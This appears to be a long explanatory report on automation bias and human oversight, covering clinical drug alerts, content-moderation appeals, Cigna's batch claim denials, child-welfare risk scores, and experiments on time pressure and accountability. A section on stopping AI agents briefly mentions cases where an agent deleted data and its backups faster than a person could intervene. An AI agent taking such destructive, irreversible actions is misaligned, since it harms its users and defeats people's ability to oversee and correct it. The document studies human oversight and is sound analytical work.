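Some alerts take little effort to follow. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes affect how their bodies break down certain common painkillers. Prescribers accepted 63% of these alerts, so they don't routinely dismiss alerts. They accepted 40% of the alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before. The figures imply that they accepted 912 of the other 949, or 96%. This fits the explanation that doctors follow alerts more often when doing so takes less effort, because changing a prescription is easier when the patient isn't used to the drug.

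However, earlier use without trouble is also evidence that the drug is safe for that patient. The kidney study suggests that prescribers respond to this evidence but rely on it too much. Most of the overrides were on renewed prescriptions, and reviewers found only 36% of those appropriate, though the figure for new prescriptions was 5%.

The effort explanation also predicts that doctors will reject wrong advice more often when they can easily reach their own view. *Black Box Warning* (2023) mentions a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases and presumably rejected it in the rest. An experienced clinician can often check a heart tracing in under a minute. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) reports that a group of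 mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations they saw, and contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists who classified images and relied little on AI. The mammography experiment fits the prediction less well, because very experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the images with a bad suggestion, although they should find it easy to rate a mammogram themselves.

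Doctors also fail to use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), some physicians could use GPT-4, a language model, while others worked through the same cases with conventional resources only. Sánchez gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, although the model scored 92% on its own. Physicians who copied its answers would have done much better. Goh and colleagues suggested that some had prompted it poorly or stuck to their first diagnosis, but they did not test these explanations. Both would fit the idea that doctors use advice less when it is harder to get or accept, because getting a useful answer took work and accepting it could mean giving up a diagnosis the physician had already reached.

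In a later trial, reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues made the advice easier to use. They tested a customised version of GPT-4 that set its diagnoses beside the clinician's and commented on where the two differed. The 70 clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they saw it after giving their own answer, compared with 75% using conventional resources.

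The clinicians who answered first were following a remedy for automation bias described earlier. Their scores for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. But the AI's opinion was no longer independent. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. To get two independent judgements, the doctor and the AI must evidently each answer before seeing the other's answer.

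### What a near-compulsory stop achieved and cost

The most direct way to test whether doctors dismiss alerts because doing so takes little effort would be to make an alert harder to dismiss and change nothing else. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania came close to this in a randomised trial published in 2010. They studied an alert about prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic, because the combination makes bleeding much more likely. Strom regarded this as one of the very few drug interactions shown to matter, so doctors had less reason to ignore the warning as a false alarm.

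The trial randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to two groups, according to Penn Medicine. In the control group, a pharmacist intervened, as was already the hospitals' procedure. In the other group, the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified that the patient needed both drugs. This step was deliberately inconvenient and required the clinician to call the pharmacy, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*.

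Strom and colleagues defined the desired response as not reordering the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57.2% of alerts in the group with the block and 13.5% in the control group. The drug interaction was equally dangerous in both groups, so the difference supports the view that effort strongly affects whether doctors override an alert. The test is imperfect because the two groups' procedures differed in more than the effort they required.

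The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the group with the block had received one of the two drugs late. None of them came to harm. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that leaving a control group without it would be unethical.

The block produced 194 alerts and 111 desired responses. At the control group's rate, there would have been about 26 desired responses, so the block led to roughly 85 extra ones and four delays, or one delay for every 21 extra responses. Whether that was worth it depends on how many serious bleeds the extra responses prevented, and the trial's main measure was orders rather than bleeds.

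That measure also counts an abandoned order as a success even if the patient needed both drugs, as some patients do, including some with HIV. About 300 patients a year at the Pennsylvania hospitals received the combination. Making an alert harder to dismiss changes how often doctors follow it, but gives them no new information about which patients need both drugs.

Ordinary alerts can be useful even when doctors override most of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviewed 69 studies and found that nearly all reported better prescribing. But an alert that changes what doctors do can cause harm if its advice is wrong for some patients. The same review notes that surgical infections rose after one hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment around heart surgery.

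One way to limit the drawbacks of compulsory stops is to reserve them for the worst dangers. At the Harvard-affiliated practices, the software made prescribers drop one of the two drugs only if the interaction was life-threatening. For interactions likely to cause serious injury, they could continue after choosing a reason from a list, and less serious warnings did not interrupt them. After the trial, the Pennsylvania hospitals had a pharmacist call whenever a doctor ordered the warfarin combination. This takes more staff time than an automatic block, but the pharmacist can find out whether the patient needs both drugs.

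## Do content moderators and other high-volume reviewers overturn automated decisions?

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, and much of their work is checking what software has flagged or removed. As with the doctors, agreeing with the software is usually quicker than disagreeing. But moderators handle many more cases than doctors do and may never learn that a decision was wrong. Insurers and child-welfare hotlines also have people check automated outputs in bulk, and two well-documented cases had nearly opposite results.

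### How a moderation queue works

A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, scores how likely each post is to break a rule. The software acts alone if the score is very high and leaves the post up if it is very low. Posts in between join a queue, where a person confirms or reverses the software's label. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a system of this kind, although its labels train other models and cannot remove a video by themselves. Quality checkers also sample the labels that the software accepted without human review.

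The thresholds determine which mistakes a moderator can correct. Only cases the system is unsure about go to the queue, so a mistake it makes with high confidence reaches a person only through a spot check or a complaint. Platforms differ widely in how much they leave to people. TikTok reported that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content in the EU in the second half of 2025 before any person had reviewed it, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. On X, software alone handled 0.25% of the posts flagged for hate speech, according to a 2024 company report that *HateBuffer* (2025) cites.

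People who review a queue of doubtful posts don't have to stay alert for a rare fault. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, an average of 38% were offensive but not hateful. A moderator who sees false alarms that often has good reason to doubt the software. In the study's simulation, platforms' reported staffing was too small to reduce exposure to hate by much, even when AI chose which tweets people reviewed.

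Moderators can usually reverse the software's label on a single post without asking anyone, but they don't control the rules, the thresholds or the pace. Employers typically set quotas and score a sample of each moderator's decisions for quality. Reversing a label takes longer than confirming it if the moderator has to look up the context, and it can lower the moderator's score if the checker agrees with the software. Confirming a wrong label is also a mistake, but a checker who sees the same label may well miss it.

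Platforms rarely publish how many seconds moderators spend on a decision, but TikTok's staffing gives a rough idea of how little time they have. It had about 3,700 moderators for the EU in the second half of 2025, judging by figures in Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026), down from 6,354 in October 2024. It removed about 112 million items in that half-year. If each moderator had worked 840 hours and only confirmed removals, they would have had about 100 seconds per item. But they also had to review posts that stayed up and deal with millions of appeals.

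### What appeals reveal about mistakes

Appeals are the best public record of platforms reconsidering automated decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge a platform's decision and bars platforms from resolving these complaints solely by automated means, as a question published by the European Parliament notes. Users have appealed 165 million decisions since the law took effect, and platforms have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

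The rate was higher in the second half of 2025, when platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome, according to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. TikTok reversed 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%. YouTube's rate may be low partly because of baseless appeals, since it issued about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints". The totals include online shops and combine appeals against automated decisions with appeals against human ones.

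Platforms often reverse decisions after a user objects. But an appeal alerts the reviewer to a possible mistake, and appealed decisions are probably wrong more often than others. We therefore can't use the reversal rate to estimate how often a moderator would reverse a wrong label that nobody had challenged.

TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions were later confirmed as accurate, yet it reversed its decision in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints, or about 7.1 million times. The two percentages are easier to reconcile when the reversals are compared with all the actions TikTok took on its own initiative. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that TikTok counted 259 million such actions for that half-year in one official report and 169 million in an official database. The reversals come to about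 3% of the first count or 4% of the second.

Users did not appeal most of the other actions. If, for illustration, 5% of those unappealed actions were wrong, there would be another 8 to 12 million mistakes, more than were found through all the successful appeals. The true error rate could be much lower, because people who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal. It could also be higher if many users don't notice the action or don't bother to appeal.

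Posts that a platform wrongly leaves up are even harder to count, because someone has to report the post and then dispute the platform's refusal to remove it. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles such disputes, reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up content reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them, according to Euronews (2026). These were again cases that someone cared enough to pursue, so the 70% figure is weak evidence about reported posts in general.

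The official data also make it hard to tell which decisions were automated. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but classified none of their decisions in the EU's database as fully automated. X classified nearly all of its decisions there as not automated, although it made them almost instantly. Platforms publish accuracy figures for their classifiers but not for the people who check them, and some of these figures are puzzling. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for user content, which would mean that its classifiers found fewer than two in every thousand violations.

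There is little evidence on how often moderators catch automated errors. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) argues that automation bias could lead moderators to agree with a biased classifier's errors, but it gives no data on how often this happens. No published experiment seems to have given professional moderators a known mix of right and wrong labels in their ordinary queue. A platform could run one and record which wrong labels and which right labels moderators reversed. It could also have a second person judge a random sample of confirmed decisions without seeing the software's label. If it published the time spent on each decision, others could check whether faster moderators miss more errors.

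### Accepting or flagging an AI's figures

The closest large experiment used company reports instead of posts. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online participants to check ten figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted the errors. Participants saw the table on the same screen and either accepted the figure or flagged it as incorrect.

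Beck and colleagues randomly varied three features of the task. Some participants had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged a figure, while the others only had to flag it. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, to test whether early impressions last. Half the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus if they finished among the most accurate tenth. The researchers then measured performance on the remaining seven figures, four of which were wrong.

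Participants who had to type a correction accepted more of the wrong figures. This tests the effort explanation better than the Pennsylvania warfarin trial did, because the researchers could change how much work disagreeing took without changing the rest of the procedure. But the effect was small, and participants who had to type a correction also flagged fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, a difference that disappeared after statistical adjustment.

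In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have made people stricter about what they flagged but to have barely changed how well they could tell right figures from wrong ones. While looking for a better value, some participants may also have found that the AI's figure was right.

Neither the bonus nor the first three figures made a meaningful difference, but the bonus was small and most people could not win it, so stronger incentives might still help. The type of error mattered a great deal. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented values and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. Even motivated people can't reliably flag an error if they don't know why it is wrong, and participants caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure.

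Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more negative views accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, even though they also flagged more correct ones. This is a correlation, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results.

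Their advantage may also depend on how common the errors were. Four of the seven figures were wrong, which favored suspicious participants. Flagging everything would have scored 57%, and accepting everything 43%. In a queue where one output in a hundred is faulty, the same suspicion would lead mostly to needless stops.

### Insurance denials signed in batches

In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software known as PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the conditions for which Cigna approved the test or treatment. Former employees said that when the diagnosis was not on the list, a company doctor signed the denial in a batch with others, without seeing the patient's records. One former Cigna doctor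 said it took 10 seconds to sign 50 denials.

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the doctor's signature was supposed to be the human check. Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) describes PxDx as simple code-matching software, not AI, for relatively low-cost procedures. The company says that the review takes place after treatment and so denies nobody care, and that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code.

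We don't know how many of the 300,000 denials were mistakes, so the 1.2-second figure doesn't show what share of mistakes the doctors caught. But if the former employees are right, the doctors could not have caught a mistake that only the patient's file would reveal. One patient's doctor had ordered a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna denied the claim and upheld the denial on appeal, partly because the patient had no previously documented deficiency. An outside doctor later found the test medically necessary. Such corrections depend on patients who persist, and Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% would appeal a PxDx denial.

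This looks more like a process that left out the checking than like automation bias. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the development of PxDx, said that reviewing each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more doctors. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled, so a doctor who stopped to open files would have fallen behind colleagues who did not.

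Another part of Cigna's operation shows how this pressure could affect a slower reviewer. Debby Day, a doctor who reviewed cases that nurses had flagged for denial, consistently cleared fewer than her colleagues. The company put her on a performance improvement programme before she retired in 2022, according to Newser. Cigna calls her a disgruntled former employee and denies that its policies encourage denials. The target for a request to approve treatment in advance was four minutes, far longer than 1.2 seconds, but Day recalled other doctors telling her that they could not do a good job in that time, according to a ProPublica story republished by PNHP, a US doctors' group.

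### Why child-welfare screeners overrode wrong scores

Screeners at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had much more information to work with. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scored each case from 1 to 20 for the risk of later harm. A fault in the software made some scores wrong, often because the program read information in the county's records as zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen and the decisions they had made.

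The screeners often acted against scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those with a higher correct score for investigation, compared with around 30% of the others. After visiting the investigated families, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and for 15% of the rest. The screeners therefore seem to have picked out families who needed help, rather than just being cautious.

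Scores that were too high had a weaker effect on the screeners' decisions. The software labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation. Screeners still did so for 34% of all cases with this label and 43% of those that should not have had it, a modest sign that they could tell when the label was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear pattern for overestimated scores below the top range.

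The screeners heard the call and could look up the family's history, so they could judge a case to be serious whatever its score, without having to notice that the software was broken. The records remained correct even when the software had misread them, and the screeners had time to consult them. According to the former employees, Cigna's doctors saw neither the patient's records nor anything else that could contradict the software.

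The screeners also had more discretion in practice than Cigna's doctors, despite having less formal power. They had to ask a supervisor before stopping an investigation in a "mandatory" case, yet they refused one in a third of these cases. The county expected them to weigh the score against everything else they knew. Cigna's doctors could refuse a denial, but the process gave them little reason to do so and counted how many cases they cleared. The stakes differed too, since a screener who wrongly closes a case may leave a child in danger.

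With so many differences, the comparison can't show which mattered most. *Bias in the Loop* suggests that information and time are not enough by themselves. Its participants had the source table in front of them and spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven figures, but still missed most of the errors that they needed to know the rules to spot. The screeners had learned to judge cases before the software arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect this experience helped, and ask whether people hired afterwards, who have never worked without a score, would do as well.

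## Does time pressure make people stop less often?

Cigna's doctors had far less time per case than the child-welfare screeners, but the two jobs differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show how much time mattered. In an experiment, researchers can change only how much time people have.

People under time pressure may see the evidence only briefly, have a deadline for each answer, or work to a quota, so that checking one case carefully leaves less time for the others. They can still stop the system in all these situations, but they may be worse at judging when to. If a system acts before anyone could respond, better judgement, training or motivation makes no difference.

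### What people miss when they have less time

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) analysed data from 45 novices who looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Some had 10 seconds per bag and others had 5. In half of the trials, an automated aid advised them whether the bag contained a weapon.

People with 10 seconds judged 90.4% of the bags correctly, and people with 5 seconds judged 83.7% correctly. Most of the extra errors were missed weapons. People with 5 seconds caught about 9 percentage points fewer of the weapons and wrongly flagged 4 points more of the harmless bags. Half of the bags contained a weapon, so these changes partly offset each other, and the share of all bags flagged fell by less than 3 points. An airport that tracked only how often its screeners stopped a bag would have seen little sign of the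 drop in accuracy.

Some of the extra misses may have occurred because the researchers counted a bag as safe if someone ran out of time. An approval system that goes ahead when nobody answers has the same weakness, but a permission prompt that blocks the action until someone answers does not.

*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, by Tatasciore and Loft, used a task closer to the use of stop authority. Participants had 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They detected fewer of the automation's errors when they had only 12 seconds, according to a summary by Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*. Making the automation more transparent did not offset this effect.

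People can miss more faults under time pressure without trusting the machine more. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each pair disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds, but people had unlimited time to answer. They gave a first answer, saw a simulated face-recognition system's answer, and then gave a final one. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. It was wrong about two of the 26 pairs at each viewing time.

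People were less accurate on the pairs the system got wrong when they had less time to view the faces. The system's wrong answers also misled people at every viewing time, reducing their accuracy on these pairs between their first and final answers by 44% after 2 seconds of viewing, 45% after 5 seconds and 31% after 10. The differences between these drops were not statistically reliable, so the experiment does not show that time pressure made people more likely to accept the system's errors. But with only two errors per person at each viewing time, it could easily have missed a real effect.

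### Whether people rely more on the machine

Hua and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often under time pressure, on 17.7% of face pairs after 2 seconds of viewing and 14.8% after 10. A simpler explanation than growing deference is that people make more mistakes in their first answers when they see the faces only briefly, so they disagree more often with a system that is usually right. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that people changed their answers in around half of these disagreements with either viewing time.

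Overall, people rejected the system's answers too often. Their final answers were right for 78.9% of pairs, compared with 92.3% for the system. They made about 16 mistakes in 78 pairs. At most six of these could have come from accepting the system's errors, so in the other ten or more, people rejected a correct answer. The participants were untrained, were recruited online and worked on a task that most people find hard, but the result suggests that hurried people can stop a system too often and still miss its faults.

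When people answer with a number, researchers can measure how far advice moves them. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. An AI system estimates 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The formula is undefined when the advice matches the initial estimate. A high weight isn't necessarily a mistake, because moving towards good advice improves the estimate.

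In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. They had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. With the countdown, a variant of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1 rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically reliable increase.

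Yet the countdown did not make automation bias more frequent. Rosbach and colleagues counted how often experts replaced a correct first estimate with a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% each time.

The experts could rely more on the AI without making more of these errors because the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. They chose 25% because one kind of DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells. The pathologist in the example would move from 20% to 29.6% with a weight of 0.48, and to 30.8% with a weight of 0.54. Both estimates are above 25%, so the extra reliance doesn't affect whether the answer is correct. Stopping a system is also a yes-or-no decision, so a modest rise in reliance would change only the close ones.

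The errors may have become larger under time pressure. The experts' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points in the 19 cases with the countdown and by 19.4 points in the 19 without it. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reported that reliance on the wrong estimates in these cases also rose, from 0.58 to 0.65. But the cases were few and varied widely, and the researchers did not test whether these differences were statistically reliable.

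The 7% figure is uncertain too. An expert who looks at the same image again after two weeks may well give a different answer even without advice, and no comparison group repeated the task without the AI. Some of the 38 errors may therefore have had nothing to do with the AI. But the 560 estimates include many for which the AI was right, so the chance that a wrong AI estimate misled an expert could be well above 7%.

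With the AI, the experts' typical error fell from 15.3 points to 12.2 when there was a countdown and from 13.6 to 11.7 when there was no countdown. Relying more on a machine can be sensible for someone who has too little time to do the job well alone.

### Why the experiments disagree

Some researchers report that time pressure makes people rely less on automation, but an experiment that Rosbach and colleagues cite for this is not clear evidence of it. Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage, and their main results concern accuracy. When the automated advice came before people inspected the bag, having less time made them less accurate with or without the aid. When it came afterwards, only people without the aid became less accurate. Salatino and colleagues cite the same experiment as a warning about overreliance, because people agreed with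 many incorrect recommendations.

The 2021 luggage experiment found no change in reliance under time pressure, and Rieger and colleagues suggest two reasons. The time limits were milder than those in earlier studies where reliance had risen. The aid was no more accurate than the participants, who judged 88.3% of bags correctly without it and 86.3% with it, so relying on it more would not have helped. In the face-matching experiment, by contrast, the system was far more accurate than the people it advised.

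The order in which people see the advice may also matter. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two experiments with seemingly opposite results. In one, by Rastogi and colleagues, people saw an AI prediction at the start, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. In the other, by Cao and colleagues, people decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation, and those with more time were more likely to accept it. In both experiments, people with less time seem to have stayed closer to whatever came first, whether that was the AI's prediction or their own decision. If so, time pressure could make people less likely to reject an agent's bad proposal at a permission prompt, where they normally see the proposal before they have formed a view.

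In the face-matching study, people answered first and changed their answers more often under pressure. This doesn't contradict the pattern, because only their viewing time was short. They had as long as they wanted to reconsider, unlike someone with a deadline for the answer itself. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) fits the pattern less well. It reports that overreliance on advice given after a first decision increased marginally under time pressure, though the researchers caution that this probably depends on how rushed people were before and after they saw the advice.

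Time pressure can also make people worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People answered, saw an AI's advice, and then gave a final answer. The advice was wrong for half of the reviews. For some reviews, people earned a 50-cent bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. They rushed more than they had to on these, taking about 20 seconds, compared with 30 seconds on reviews without the limit.

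The time limit harmed people's decisions most when they also saw an explanation of the advice written by ChatGPT. They less often accepted advice that would have corrected a mistake, and they less often kept a correct answer when the advice was wrong. Greater trust in the AI could explain why they kept fewer correct answers, but it would also have led them to accept more good advice. Across all the groups, though, the evidence that people kept fewer correct answers was stronger than the evidence that they accepted less good advice. The explanations may not have helped people judge the advice, because ChatGPT could write one for either answer.

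Extra time helps only if people can use it to reach a better answer. Haduong and Smith also tried deducting money for wrong answers. People then spent 40% longer on their first answer, but their accuracy hardly changed. This is probably because people usually do little better than chance at spotting fake reviews, however long they look.

The best-supported conclusion from these experiments is that people judge less well when they have less time, so they catch fewer faults. With less time, they also rely more on automation in some tasks, especially where it is better than they are. This often improves the average result. In Mastrianni and colleagues' own experiment, for example, 35 medical providers made time-limited decisions about simulated trauma patients. They were right more often with AI information and recommendations than without AI support, even though some recommendations were wrong.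 But greater reliance does the most harm when the system is wrong, which is when a designated person is needed.

Hurried people may also feel slightly less responsible. Salatino and colleagues had 36 military cadets and officers decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks, with 4 or 15 seconds for each decision. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average sense of responsibility was 70.8 with 4 seconds and 73.3 with 15. The researchers reported that time had no effect on how often people attacked, so it is unclear whether so small a difference affects what people do.

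### Deadlines and quotas over a working day

Most of these experiments gave people seconds, but people at work often have hours to meet a deadline. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 40 experienced freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. The researchers recorded how the developers worked and estimated how many steps the same work would have taken without AI. The offloading score is the share of those steps that AI saved, so a job that would take 20 steps without AI and takes 12 with it scores 0.4.

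Developers with one hour averaged 0.451, and those with four hours averaged 0.308. The one-hour group also reused more of the AI's output directly and went back and forth with it less. The groups did not differ reliably on other measures, including the share of AI-written code that developers kept and how mentally demanding they found the work. A manager who relied on those measures could miss the difference.

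The experiment was designed to validate the score, which makes it weaker evidence about time pressure than it appears from the numbers. Padmakumar and colleagues took it as known that pressure increases reliance and treated the higher score as a sign that their measure worked. Handing work to an AI is also different from failing to stop it. The score is still relevant to stopping because developers with higher scores generally understood their finished programs less well, and people are less likely to notice a fault in a program they don't understand. However, some developers who used AI heavily to learn about unfamiliar tasks understood their programs well.

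Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in real pathology comes from the number of samples, so their 10-second limit may not reproduce how experts behave at work. Unlike someone facing a countdown, someone with a quota can spend longer on a suspicious case, but has to take that time from other cases.

Suppose a reviewer has to get through 400 cases in eight hours, which allows 72 seconds for each. One ten-minute investigation takes less than 2 seconds from each of the other cases. But if one case in ten needs ten minutes, those 40 cases take up 6 hours and 40 minutes, leaving about 13 seconds for each of the other 360. The reviewer has to skip most of the investigations, rush everything else or miss the quota. An experiment that gives every case its own timer doesn't capture this trade-off.

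### When the system acts faster than a person can respond

A pilot on an unstable approach at 1,000 feet has about a minute to abandon the landing, but someone watching an AI agent may have only seconds. Suppose an agent acts every 2 seconds and one of its actions is harmful. If the person needs 5 seconds to notice the problem, 10 to understand it and 2 to press stop, the agent takes eight more actions in those 17 seconds. These figures are illustrative, and an organisation would need to measure how long its own staff take.

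The 5-second figure applies only if the person is already watching. If they check the agent's log every five minutes instead, a harmful action will go unseen for two and a half minutes on average, and the agent will take another 75 actions in that time.

The agent could work more slowly, or the software could wait before carrying out each action. This table shows what would have happened by the time the person pressed stop, 17 seconds after the harmful action appeared on the screen. It assumes that the agent can plan its next action without waiting for the result of the last one.

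| How the agent works | Harmful action carried out? | Further actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Acts every 2 seconds | Yes | 8 |
| Acts every 10 seconds | Yes | 1 |
| Acts every 20 seconds | Yes | 0 |
| Acts every 2 seconds, with a 10-second hold | Yes | 3 |
| Acts every 2 seconds, with a 20-second hold | No | 0 |

Slowing the agent down limits the damage that follows a harmful action but doesn't prevent the action. To prevent it, the hold has to be longer than the person's whole response time. If the agent needs the result of each action before it can choose the next, a 20-second hold on every action would lengthen a 100-action job from 3 minutes and 20 seconds to nearly 37 minutes. Holding only the actions that nobody can undo would add much less time. If there were five of them, the job would take five minutes.

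A hold gives a person time to respond to an action that stands out, but not to read every action. At 10 seconds per action, they can understand six actions a minute while the agent produces 30. Unless the agent waits for them, they fall behind by 24 actions every minute, however long the hold is, and someone or something has to choose which actions they look at. A fault among the rest will go through unseen.

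The eight further actions matter less if people can reverse them. An edit to a document is easy to undo if the software keeps earlier versions, whereas a payment or an email may be impossible to take back. Backups help only if the agent can't delete them too, and in both Grigorev's case and PocketOS's it could. Even a reversible action can have permanent effects if someone relies on it before it is corrected, for example by ordering goods based on a wrong stock figure.

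If stopping the agent is harmless and easy to reverse, the person can press stop before they understand the problem. They would then press it after 7 seconds instead of 17, and the agent would take three further actions instead of eight. This will lead to more needless stops, but each does little harm if the agent can resume where it left off. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. With these timings, someone who waited to understand it would have pressed stop eight seconds too late, while someone who stopped the agent first would have had two seconds left, although some of the data might already have been deleted.

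## Does making one person answerable change what they do?

A person who has enough time to stop a system may still let a fault through if nobody will ask them about it afterwards. Organisations put a named person in charge partly to prevent this. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes responsibility, an obligation to do something, from accountability, a readiness to explain what one did. Naming someone is supposed to create both. Researchers have tested whether being answerable changes behaviour by telling some people before a task that they will have to answer for it, and comparing them with people who were not told this.

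### Telling people they will have to answer

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known of these experiments in 2000, using a flight simulation with an automated aid. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors than students who did not. Making students answerable for other aspects of the task did not help. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) recommends both kinds of accountability that reduced errors, and contrasts them with improving people's AI skills, which does not reliably reduce automation bias.

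An organisation can easily choose a form of accountability that doesn't work. Cigna, for example, held its doctors accountable with monthly scorecards that counted how many cases they had handled.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a smaller experiment that supports the same conclusion. In it, 52 undergraduates identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the 60% aid made more identification errors than those with the 80% aid, unless they were held accountable. Each of the four groups had only about 13 students.

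Professional pilots did not respond in the same way. In the experiment with the false engine-fire message, the researchers made some of the pilots accountable, and this did not significantly change their performance. The pilots who *felt* accountable did check more, but this is only a correlation, because the researchers could not control which pilots felt that way. A careful pilot may both check the instruments and take responsibility seriously, without either causing the other. The pilots also described their feelings after the flight, when those who had checked had more reason to think of themselves as accountable. And the researchers found the pattern in a later analysis, not in the comparison they had set up.

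The same caution applies to the earliest report on the subject, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996). It describes accountability as an intervention, but the result in its abstract is about people who "perceived themselves as accountable".

Kupfer and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested something closer to what an employer might do. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to imagine they were recruiters and choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. An AI dashboard rated the applicants, and the researchers had planted three errors in the ratings for each job. One group received only basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems had made errors. A third read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they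 would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

People in the third group agreed more strongly than those in the basic group that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible (an average of 3.50 out of 5, compared with 2.64). But for the first job, the software recorded them opening an average of 10.5 pages of detailed information about the applicants, compared with 8.3 in the basic group, a difference that was not statistically reliable. The group that had read about errors opened an average of 15.2. Like the pilots who remembered indicators that had never been there, the students who felt responsible seem to have overestimated how much they checked.

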